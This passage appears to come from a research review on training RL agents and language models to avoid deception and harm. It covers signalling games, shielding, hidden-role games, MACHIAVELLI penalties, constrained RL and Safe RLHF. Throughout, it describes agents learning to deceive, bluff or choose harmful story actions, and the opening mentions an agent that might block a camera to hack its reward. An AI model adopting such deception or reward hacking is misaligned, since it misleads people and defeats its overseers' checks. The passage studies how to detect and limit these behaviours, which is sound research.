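This looks like a very large loss of performance in exchange for safety, but the training was too short to establish that. Heath ran most settings with a single random seed and used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. AI agents also wrote parts of the code and carried out some of the runs. Longer training might teach the box-pushing agent to do the task, or to hack. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has had little chance to discover that it could block the camera first, so the absence of hacking may reflect incompetence as much as good incentives.

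## Games in which one player can mislead another

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on manipulation, where the agent changes a person's position or tastes. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, 2023) tried the same method on deception between two players. Their games are small enough to solve by hand, so too little training can't explain a disappointing result.

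### Tests for belief, intention and deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund define beliefs and intentions by behaviour, so that a program can check for them. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would have acted differently after observing that the claim is false. By this test, a person who leaves home without an umbrella, but would have taken one on seeing rain, believes the weather is dry.

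Under the test for intention, an agent that chose one policy over another intended to bring about an outcome if it would have been content with the other policy had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did. For example, a shop assistant praises an ugly coat to make a sale. If the sale were certain anyway, the assistant would give an honest opinion, so the praise was intended to produce the sale.

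Deception requires both that the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision and that the target falsely believes a claim the signaller does not believe.

### What honesty costs in the war game

In the war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which it is. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack.

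The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack. It earns another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and nothing otherwise.

The signaller's best policy is to defend every time, and the target's best reply is to attack only a signaller that retreats. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating, and a target that leaves every defender alone is right nine times in ten.

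A weak signaller that defends is deceiving the target. The target holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen weakness. It therefore has a false belief that the signaller does not share. To test for intention, suppose that the target never attacked. Always defending would still earn an average of 2.9, but an honest signaller, which retreats when weak, would earn 3 every time. The signaller would switch to honesty, so it was defending to prevent an attack.

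The bluff is a mild form of deception. It hides a weakness that an honest retreat would have revealed, but a signaller that always defends gives the target no information. The target would have held back without any signal, because nine in ten signallers are strong.

The averages below, calculated from the paper's payoffs, show how much reward the signaller loses by being honest. They assume a target that attacks only when the signaller retreats.

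| Signaller's policy | Reward when strong | Reward when weak | Signaller's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 1 |

The signaller earns 0.1 less when it is honest than when it bluffs, a loss of about 3 per cent of its reward. The target earns 0.1 more, so the two players together earn 3.8 either way.

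The performance lost by removing deception also depends on how often signallers are weak. If a share w of them are weak, always defending earns 3 − w and honesty earns 3 − 2w, so honesty earns w less. But the bluff works only while w is below one half, when bluffs are rare enough for the target to keep trusting the signal. Above that, the target does better by attacking a signaller that always defends.

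### Removing the signaller's influence

Sahbane and colleagues apply a path-specific objective by deleting the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision. Only the 1 point for a suitable action then depends on the signaller's choice, so a weak signaller learns to retreat. When used in the original game, this policy earns 2.8, the most an honest signaller can earn.

The method works here partly because a weak signaller has a separate reason to retreat. If weak signallers also earned their point by defending, the path-specific agent would always defend, and the target would form the same false beliefs as before and lose the same 0.1. This would not be deception by the test above, because the signaller would defend whether or not the target was watching. As in the recommender simulation, removing an agent's motive to cause an effect does not always prevent the effect.

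In the other game, the signaller can earn rewards only by influencing the target. The target has to guess a number, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The signaller knows the number and sends a report, and it earns a reward when the target guesses correctly. But one time in ten, the signaller can earn more if the target guesses the next number up, with 0 following 2. The target does not know when this happens.

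An honest signaller always reports the true number, while a deceptive one reports the next number whenever that earns it a higher reward. The target should follow the report either way, because even the deceptive signaller tells the truth nine times in ten, and a blind guess is right only one time in three.

When Sahbane and colleagues removed the signaller's influence on the target, the signaller learned nothing. Every report earned the same reward in the edited game, so training did not favor true reports over false or random ones. The target had no information and could only guess.

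In a made-up example, a correct guess earns the signaller 1, and a guess of the next number earns it 2 in the 10% of cases where that guess is worth more. The deceptive policy then earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, honest reporting earns 1, and the signaller earns 0.4 if the target guesses at random. Compared with deception, honest reporting lowers the signaller's average reward by 0.1, and removing its influence on the target lowers it by 0.7.

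Sahbane and colleagues conclude from this that, more generally, an agent that gains nothing by influencing a person will not deceive them, but also will not teach, persuade or coordinate with them. If an assistant's whole job is to inform people, removing the reward it gets through influencing them would remove its reward for doing that job.

### Shielding

Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and restricts what the agent may learn. It adapts shielding, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced to reinforcement learning to keep agents safe while they explore. A shield is a separate program between the agent and its environment. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's choice with a safe action if that choice is unsafe.

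The shield should interfere as little as possible, but it has to plan ahead. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the shield has to block any action after which the car could no longer stop in time. This requires at least a rough model of how the environment behaves.

Sahbane and colleagues shield whole policies instead of single actions. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a reference policy that is known to be safe.
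2. Calculate a candidate policy that earns the highest reward.
3. Go through every possible setting of the game, meaning every combination of facts such as the signaller's type, and test whether the candidate deceives the target in any of them.
4. If it does, reject it and keep the reference policy. If it never does, make it the new reference policy.
5. Continue the search from there.

Suppose the reference policy in the war game is the honest one, which earns 2.8. Always defending earns 2.9, so it becomes a candidate. It passes the test when the signaller is strong, because the target's belief is true, but fails when the signaller is weak. The shield therefore rejects it, and the agent remains honest.

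The guessing game has six settings, since there are three numbers and the next number either gives a higher reward or does not. The deceptive policy fails the shield's check in three of them. Honest reporting passes in all six, so the shield allows it. With shielding, the agents therefore learned the best honest policy in both games, while with the path-specific objective they did so only in the war game. Without either method, they learned to deceive.

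Shielding does better because it tests for deception directly. The path-specific objective removes all influence on the target, whereas the shield permits any influence that does not create a false belief. The shield is in effect a constraint that sets the limit on deception to zero. It leaves the reward for deceiving the target in place, so only the test prevents deception.

### What the shield needs to know

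The test is exact in these games because the program has complete information about them, so it can calculate what each player would have done in other circumstances and try every setting. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that this could become impossible in larger games. A game with only 20 independent yes-or-no facts would have more than a million settings.

They suggest testing a random sample of settings instead. But deception benefits a player in these games because it is rare, so a random sample can easily miss it. If a policy deceives in one setting out of a thousand, a sample of 100 will miss the deception about nine times in ten. If that happened, the policy would become the new reference.

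The games also last only one step, and the target's policy never changes, so they exclude lies that benefit the signaller later and targets that grow suspicious. A fixed target is reasonable when lies are too rare to be worth guarding against. But if the target also learned, its beliefs would change along with its policy, and a signaller that had passed the test might need testing again.

The algorithm also needs a safe policy to start from. That policy is obvious in the war game, but a designer who wants an honest negotiator may not have one, and may be using reinforcement learning for that reason. The choice of this reference policy matters because the test for intention compares each candidate with it, so a different reference can change the result. Sahbane and colleagues also do not know whether the search reliably finds good safe policies in general.

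Better software has removed some practical obstacles to shielding, but shielding still requires a model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) released a tool that builds shields for environments with random events and several players, some of whom may be hostile. For each action, the tool calculates the probability that the agent will later enter an unsafe state, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every action is too risky, it allows only the least risky ones.

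Designers still have to provide a model of the environment and a formal description of what counts as unsafe. This is feasible in the grid worlds Pranger and Könighofer use to demonstrate their tool, where an unsafe state can be a position on the map. A false belief is harder to describe because it depends on what another player would have done with better information. Sahbane and colleagues could calculate what the target would have done only because they knew its policy.

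### A bonus for misleading other players

In the two signalling games, no reward component explicitly rewards deception. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) added such a component to a more complicated game and compared players trained with and without it.

The game Rescue the General resembles party games such as Werewolf, in which players conceal which side they are on. The main version has four blue soldiers, one red soldier and one green one. The blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red soldier has to find the general and kill him. The green soldier earns points only by cutting down trees.

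Each soldier sees only the tiles around it. Only the red soldier can see which team a visible soldier belongs to, so blue soldiers have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side. The soldiers can move and shoot but cannot talk, so those actions are the only evidence about their roles.

The red soldier earns 10 if the general dies, loses 10 if the blue team rescues him and earns 5 if time runs out. Nothing in these rewards mentions deception. To encourage it, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser added a bonus based on how each action should change another player's beliefs. They first calculate the ratio

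ρ = probability of the action given the soldier's true role ÷ probability of the action given the observer's current beliefs about that role.

If the observer updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability it assigns to the true role by ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, so it is positive when the action lowers that probability and negative when the action raises it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a soldier is red. A red soldier would walk towards a tree 10 per cent of the time, and a soldier from another team 40 per cent of the time. The observer therefore expects this action with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34, so ρ is 0.1 / 0.34, or about 0.29. If the soldier is red, walking towards the tree earns a bonus of about 1.2 and reduces the observer's suspicion from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

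The soldier cannot see what others believe, so during training a second neural network learns to predict how other players would interpret the soldier's actions. A red soldier can therefore shoot the general without losing much of its bonus if it predicts that nobody will understand what it is shooting at. It also gains little by trying to deceive a player who already knows its role.

### With and without the bonus

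Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser trained eight sets of players from scratch, each for 300 million interactions. In four sets, the red soldier received the bonus, weighted to make up about a quarter of its reward. In the other four, the weight was zero. They then mixed opponents from all eight sets and compared the scores.

At the end of training, red soldiers trained with the bonus averaged −7.21 points, and those trained without it averaged −8.71. The worst possible score is −10, so both groups usually lost. If every game had ended in a killing or a rescue, these averages would mean that red won about 14 per cent of games with the bonus and 6 per cent without it. The difference is statistically significant, but it appeared only at the end of training, and Aitchison and colleagues call the effect on scores minor.

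Red soldiers trained without the bonus did not learn to deceive. The experimenters could check this because they calculated the bonus for every player, including those that never received it. Red soldiers that received the bonus learned to get a lot of it.

The blue players' beliefs support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 (±0.08) to other players' true roles when they trained against deceptive red soldiers, and 0.707 (±0.07) when they trained against the others. These ranges overlap, and both include 0.659, the score for a simple guess based on the number of soldiers in each team. Aitchison and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deception left the blue players worse informed than if they had observed nothing.

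The result is encouraging for a reward with a separate component for deception. Leaving that component out produced players that did not deceive and lowered performance by 1.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10. As with the reward for lying in Keane and colleagues' card game, the designers knew which component to remove because they had put it there.

The experiment does not show what happens when designers remove the bonus after players have learned to deceive. The players would need further training without the bonus, and even then they might keep deceiving, because the deceptive red soldiers scored slightly better on the game's own rewards.

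Removing a reward component that encourages deception can also improve task performance. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) studied autonomous systems that mislead an adversary about their goals. They added a term that favours misleading behaviour, and the resulting policies still earned at least 98 per cent of the best non-deceptive reward, so deleting the term would recover at most 2 per cent.

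### Deception that the task itself rewards

Aitchison and colleagues suggest that the red soldiers may have failed to deceive without a bonus either because deception is worth less to red than the researchers expected or because a useful deceptive strategy is hard to learn. The second explanation has some support, since players that learned to deceive scored higher in the game. But the bonus may also have helped them in other ways, because it gave them feedback on every action, while the game rewards red only at the end.

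Deleting the bonus solves the problem permanently if deception gives the player no advantage, but if deception is advantageous and hard to discover, deletion only delays it until a better learner comes along.

The game's ordinary rewards can be enough to produce deception, as they did in the green soldier. It never received the bonus and had no side to conceal in the fight over the general. It acted honestly at first but learned during training to disguise its role. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red soldiers were pretending to be green, which made blue players hostile to green soldiers. A green soldier would then have had to hide its role to survive and cut down trees.

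The disguise may not be deception in Sahbane and colleagues' sense, since the researchers who ran this experiment measured only whether green's actions were misleading, not whether green intended to mislead anyone. If their explanation is right, only the reward component for cutting trees could have rewarded the disguise, and deleting that component would leave the green soldier with no task.

Bluffing in card games raises the same difficulty. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly to play a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds a few hidden digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. If the final bid is correct, the bidder collects 1 unit from each of the other players. Otherwise, the bidder pays each of them 1 unit. Solly learned by playing against itself, with these winnings as its reward and no bonus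 for bluffing.

Solly nevertheless bluffed more than its experienced human opponents, often by rebidding, which means making another bid after everyone has challenged the last one. In three-player games, Solly rebid in about 33 per cent of hands, compared with about 8 per cent for each human. Players can also rebid with a strong hand, so these figures are not an exact count of bluffs. Solly won 54 per cent of the three-player hands, but 100 hands were too few to show that it was better than its opponents.

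Solly receives the same reward for a successful bluff as for any other successful bid, so a designer who wanted to make it honest would have no separate reward component to remove. Dewey and colleagues had no reason to make it honest, since all the players expect bluffing.

Training on honest examples does not remove a game's incentive to deceive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) discusses Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its developers wanted it to be largely honest and trained its dialogue model on truthful messages. But Cicero also filtered out messages that would reveal its hostile plans, so it could talk of cooperation while preparing an attack. The paper attributes this deception to the game, which punishes players who disclose such plans.

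They also doubt that the bonus in Rescue the General would work outside games. It requires a fixed group of players with definite roles, actions that others can observe, and opponents who update their beliefs in a predictable way. If designers are unlikely to use such a bonus, experiments that remove it have limited practical value.

Later work on Rescue the General suggests that a stronger learner may not need the bonus. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, trained players to consider how their next few actions would change what others believe about their role. The players learn which beliefs lead to higher rewards in the game and favour actions that produce them. The reward has no component for deception or honesty, so a player can conceal its role from enemies and reveal it to allies, depending on which leads to higher rewards.

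Across several hidden-role games, agents trained with this method earned more reward than agents trained with either the standard method or the 2022 bonus. The gains were largest in games that combine cooperation with conflict, so some may come from informing allies rather than deceiving enemies. But the red soldiers in 2022 may have stayed honest partly because it was difficult to discover how a false belief several steps ahead could help them win, and this method removes that difficulty.

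## Text adventure games that reward harmful acts: penalties compared with constraints

When a task rewards deception, as Liar's Poker does, designers can keep the reward and either penalize the agent for each unwanted act or limit how many it may commit. Researchers have tested such a penalty in a collection of text adventures where players often advance by lying, stealing or killing.

Pan and colleagues released the collection, called MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. Its 134 games contain more than 572,000 scenes, with stories from Choice of Games, a platform for professionally written interactive fiction. The player reads each scene and, where the story branches, chooses one of several actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the games to test whether weaker models can oversee a stronger one.

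### How the games score harm

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions that annotators answered about the scenes. For deception, they judged whether the player lies to or misleads anyone, including through white lies, omissions, impersonation, cheating and fraud. Twelve other questions cover violations such as killing, stealing, spying and manipulation. A power score adds up the player's physical, economic and social influence and effect on other people's well-being. A disutility score counts the scenes in which the player's actions leave others worse off.

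The deception label describes what a character does in the story, not whether the agent intends to mislead anyone. An agent that chooses to impersonate a doctor may have learned only that this option leads to more points. The labels therefore measure how often an agent chooses deceptive acts, a looser standard than the test for intention in the two-player signalling games.

### Points and violations with a penalty

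Mujtaba and colleagues used 10 of the 30 games that Pan and colleagues had set aside for testing. They trained a separate agent on each for 50,000 steps, with the game's points as its only reward. In each scene s, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the points that will follow if the agent takes action a, for every available action.

A second set of agents had what Pan and colleagues call an artificial conscience. This is a language model that predicts how harmful each action is, and if the prediction exceeds a threshold, the training method subtracts a penalty λ from the estimate:

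Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

The game's points stay the same, and the agent still chooses a harmful action if it is expected to earn over λ points more than the best harmless one.

The table gives points as a percentage of those available in each game, and scales violations so that an agent choosing at random has a value of 100.

| Agent | Points | Deception | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
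| Trained on points | 29.7 | 142 | 162 |
| Trained on points, with penalty | 27.7 | 98 | 106 |
| Trained on points, half steered by a classifier | 15.6 | 79 | 100 |
| Wholly steered by a classifier | 11.9 | 65 | 95 |

Agents trained on points alone were considerably more harmful than agents choosing at random. The penalty removed nearly all of this increase and lowered the score by 2 points, or about 7 per cent. In most scenes where the unpenalised agents lied, a more honest option probably led to almost as many points. But the penalised agents still deceived about as often as an agent choosing at random.

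The last two rows show a method that Mujtaba and colleagues apply after training. A classifier estimates which actions involve a given violation, and the method mixes these estimates with the action preferences of the agent trained on points. Each agent is steered away from one kind of violation. The deception column gives results for the agent steered away from deception, while the other columns average over agents steered away from different violations.

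The agent trained on points scores high on both points and deception. The penalty reduces its deception by 43 units and its points by 2. Half steering then reduces deception by a further 19 units, but points fall by another 12. Full steering leaves the agent with no more points than random play. An agent that reads the true labels and picks the least deceptive action gets deception down to 34 with 13.1 points, but it doesn't try to score, so the experiment doesn't show how many points an agent could earn at that level of deception.

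The classifier's mistakes may explain some of the lost points. It detects about 85 per cent of deceptive choices, but its published scores imply that fewer than one in three of the choices it flags are deceptive. Some stories also require a violation before the player can continue or unlock an achievement, so the agent would lose some points even with a perfect classifier.

These averages come from only ten very different games. For the agents trained on points alone, the standard deviation of the deception score across games was 139, almost as large as the average. The agents are also dated. Each was a small network trained on a single game, and the language model that Mujtaba and colleagues tested for comparison was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023. It scored barely more points than random play, and its deception score was 108 with an instruction not to lie and 107 without one.

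Mujtaba and colleagues also found that agents steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more. In these stories, lying is often the milder alternative to violence, so penalising only violence may lead agents to lie more.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

A penalty sets the price of a violation but not the number of violations. Designers who want no more than a certain number have to guess a penalty, train the agent, count its violations and try again. A constrained problem lets them state the number directly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes it as an ordinary decision problem with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict what the policy may do. With a single limit d, the problem is to

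maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ d,

where V_R(π) is the reward that the policy π can expect and V_C(π) is its expected number of violations.

The usual way to solve the problem combines both quantities in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ[V_C(π) − d]

The non-negative number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross used a Lagrange multiplier to turn a problem with a limit on average cost into one without a limit. For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises reward minus a penalty of λ for each violation.

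Training adjusts its size by alternating between two steps. The agent improves its policy under the current λ, and then the algorithm updates λ:

λ ← max{0, λ + η[V_C(π) − d]}

Here η is a step size, which sets how quickly the penalty grows above the limit and shrinks below it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue in *Position* for constraints over fixed penalties, point out that a step size of zero gives an ordinary fixed penalty.

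They describe two practical advantages of a limit over a penalty. A limit is easier to set because it has the same units as the harm, while the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the rest of the reward. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a neural network with at least half of its connections removed, and they needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty. A constrained method can meet that target in one run. A limit also makes it harder to relax a requirement unnoticed. Raising the permitted rate of lies from 1 to 5 per cent visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty from 3 to 2 looks like tuning.

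Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit mere preferences, and that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data.

### When a fixed penalty gives the same policy

Under a 10 per cent limit on deception, the invented repair assistant gets its best average score, 9.65, by deceiving 10 per cent of the time (scoring 11) and explaining honestly otherwise (scoring 9.5). No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture. The assistant always deceives if the penalty is below 1.5 and never does if it is above. At exactly 1.5 the two strategies tie, so every mixture is equally good and nothing steers training towards 10 per cent.

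The same thing happens in larger problems. When the agent has finitely many states and actions, a graph of the highest reward any policy can earn at each level of violations consists of straight segments joined at corners. Policies that always take the same action in the same state can reach the corners, but reaching a point between two corners requires some randomness. With a fixed penalty, the best policy is at a corner, unless all the points along a segment tie for best.

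A penalty and a limit can therefore give the same policy when the limit falls on a corner. A limit of zero does if the agent can avoid violations altogether, so a large enough penalty works as well as a ban for designers who will accept no deception. The two also give the same policy when the agent would stay below the limit anyway, in which case the right penalty is zero. If the limit falls between corners, the best policy has to be random, but only slightly. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with M limits, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. An agent with a single limit on lying could follow a fixed plan through an entire adventure, except in one scene where it chooses randomly between two actions.

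Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places, and as much of the rest as possible in the third, its base. From the base it has to move to one of the other two, where it can either stay or return to the base. The best policy is to choose between its two options with a fair coin toss at every step, which divides its time equally among the three places.

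The agent cannot learn to do this from any fixed set of rewards. Suppose each step at the base earns 1. If a step at either of the other places earns less than 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. That leaves only half its time for the other two places, which should get two thirds. If one of them earns more than 1 and more than the other, the agent goes there and never leaves. If all three earn 1, every policy is equally good.

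It may seem odd that the multiplier method works at all, since at every stage it also trains the agent on a fixed penalty. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) provides part of the explanation. For each λ, take the highest value of L that any policy can reach, and then choose the λ that makes this value lowest. The result equals the best reward obtainable within the limit. For the repair assistant, the right λ is 1.5:

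- always deceiving gives 11 − 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 9.65
- always explaining honestly gives 9.5 − 1.5 × (0 − 0.1) = 9.65

Both equal the reward of the best permitted mixture. So the algorithm can find the right penalty, but that penalty alone is not enough to determine the right policy.

During training, the policy keeps switching between deception and honesty. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the assistant learns the best policy for each λ before the next update, choosing honesty if there is a tie. At first it always deceives, which exceeds the limit by 0.9, so each update adds 0.45 to λ. After four updates, λ is 1.8 and the assistant becomes honest. It is now 0.1 below the limit, so each update subtracts 0.05 until λ reaches 1.45. The assistant then deceives for one round, which raises λ to 1.9, and the cycle repeats every ten rounds.

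Averaged over the cycle, the assistant deceives in exactly 10 per cent of cases, but a developer who stops training and releases the latest policy gets an assistant that either never deceives or always does. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues link such oscillation to constraint violations and sensitivity to training settings, and look for methods whose final policy converges.

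Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multiplier λ after training. They train one policy that takes λ as an input, so it works for any value of λ. In use, λ tracks how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements. They prove that the agent then meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. This is reasonable for a patrol robot, but applied to lying, it would produce an agent that tracks how much it has lied and lies again whenever it is under the limit.

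The zero-gap result depends on the agent's freedom to mix policies. Ramirez and colleagues give an example of how a penalty can fail without that freedom. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. The correct answer lies inside the range, where sin x equals the limit. But a penalty on sin x with a weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is stricter than necessary. No weight makes the correct answer optimal, even in a tie. The multiplier method found it, but only with a modified update that damps the oscillation.

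### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the multiplier method to a language model. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains one reward model on people's overall preferences between answers. If somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so a single preference has to combine two conflicting judgements.

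Dai and colleagues asked people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harm rankings and on labels that marked each answer as safe or unsafe in 14 categories. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Separating the judgements also raised agreement between annotators to 69 per cent on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent for a single overall preference.

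Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues could not enforce this for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. The average can meet this limit even when some answers are harmful. For example, if nine answers each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero. To make the limit stricter, they added an adjustable constant to the average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images. It tracks a moving average of the cost and updates the logarithm of the multiplier so that the multiplier stays positive.

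Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that still drew harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The model's Elo rating from human judges, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons with the starting model.

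The limit may still have reduced performance. Alpaca-7B had not been through RLHF, so the gain in helpfulness over it includes everything the model learned from the helpfulness reward. Measuring the limit's effect would require comparing the model with one trained in the same way on helpfulness alone.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with fixed penalties for harm, a method they call reward shaping, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the multiplier. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. The researchers did not test weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight might exist. Finding it would have taken more training runs, which the multiplier avoids.

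### Newer constrained training

A limit on harm depends on the accuracy of the model that measures harm. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, one answer told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith, and the cost model rated it unsafe. Of 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF, the cost model rated only 94 as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were.

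Pandit and colleagues blame the rankings, because annotators comparing two safe answers must mark one as more harmful, and training then raises that answer's cost. A set of k answers yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They therefore trained their cost model on labels alone. Dai and colleagues had found the opposite, that a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The two teams used different data, so neither result settles which kind of cost model is better.

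Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the limit:

V_R(π) − λ max{0, V_C(π) − d}

This differs from an ordinary fixed penalty, which applies to every violation. In the repair example, an assistant that deceives in a share q of cases earns 9.5 + 1.5q before the penalty. With any λ above 1.5, the best choice is exactly q = 0.1, because deceptions up to the limit are not penalized and each one beyond it loses more reward than it gains. Pandit and colleagues prove that with a large enough λ, the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen small amount and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. However, the penalty depends on the policy's overall rate of violations, so training has to estimate that rate and cannot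 score each answer by itself.

Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, the new model won 54 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness. These results support the method as a whole, but they do not show how much the new penalty contributed, because the cost model changed at the same time.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other methods that change the limit or how training applies it. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average harm with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm, and SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against harm while the model generates its answer.

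### The smallest change that makes an agent behave

All these methods change what the agent maximises during training. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study how little a designer needs to change the reward so that an agent that simply maximises it will behave acceptably. They assume that the designer has a complete model of the environment and a list of the allowed actions in each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only allowed actions in the states it visits.

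The designer replaces the original reward R with a new reward R̂, such that every policy within a margin ε of the best under R̂ is admissible. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual rewards. The designer wants a small change but also wants the agent to do well under R, and so minimises

size of the change − w × (performance under R),

where w sets the relative importance of performance.

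The problem is easy when the agent's actions do not affect which states come next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. In each state, the solution raises the reward of the best allowed action and lowers the other rewards that exceed a certain threshold. For example, the repair assistant has rewards of 11 for deception, 9.5 for honest explanation and 8 for plain honesty, with a required margin of 0.5. The smallest change lowers deception to 10 and raises honest explanation to 10.5, a change of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. A penalty on deception alone would have to lower its reward from 11 to 9, a change of 2. Deleting the approval component lowers the three totals by 6, 4 and 2, a change of about 7.5. Unlike the two smaller changes, it does not require the designer to recognise lies.

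In general, the loss depends on how much the forbidden actions are worth. Let Δ be the difference in performance under R between the best policy of all and the best admissible one. Banihashem and colleagues prove that

size of the change + w × (performance given up) ≥ [w + (1 − γ)/2] × Δ,

where γ is the discount factor. They also prove an upper bound that grows in proportion to Δ, plus a term for the margin. If an honest policy does almost as well as a dishonest one, the lower bound is close to zero. If dishonesty is very profitable, the designer has to make a large change, accept much lower performance, or both.

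When actions do affect later states, finding the smallest change is NP-hard: no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Earlier work on attackers who tamper with rewards showed that making the agent follow one chosen policy is much easier. But here any admissible policy will do, so the designer must also find the one that requires the smallest change. With 20 states and two allowed actions in each, there are more than a million candidates.

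Minimising the reward changes needed to induce an admissible policy is hard partly because there are many candidates, and partly because the choices of action interact. An action in one state determines which other states the agent visits, and therefore which other rewards the designer has to change. Finding the best-performing admissible policy is easy even with as many candidates, because the designer can rule out the forbidden actions, as a shield does.

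Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest change to within a certain factor is NP-hard. That factor can be almost as large as the square root of the number of state–action pairs, so for 10,000 pairs it would be close to 100. They prove this by translating a known hard puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some of the sets in a collection of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once.

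Banihashem and colleagues therefore use a search that starts from the best-performing admissible policy and looks for alternatives that better balance performance against the size of the change to the reward. They tried it in three small grid worlds. In one, the goals are worth 50, 10 and 5, and reaching the 50 requires a forbidden action. The best admissible policy heads for the 10, but the search selected the 5 because making the agent prefer that goal required a much smaller change to the reward. In another, the agent earns points by walking on grass that the designer wants to protect, and the search again selected a worse-performing route that required a smaller change. In the third, where the agent must avoid a cliff edge, the best-performing safe route also gave the best balance.

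The search needs a table of every state and action, so it works for grids with a few dozen squares but not for a language model. Larger problems would need a neural network in place of the table, and Banihashem and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

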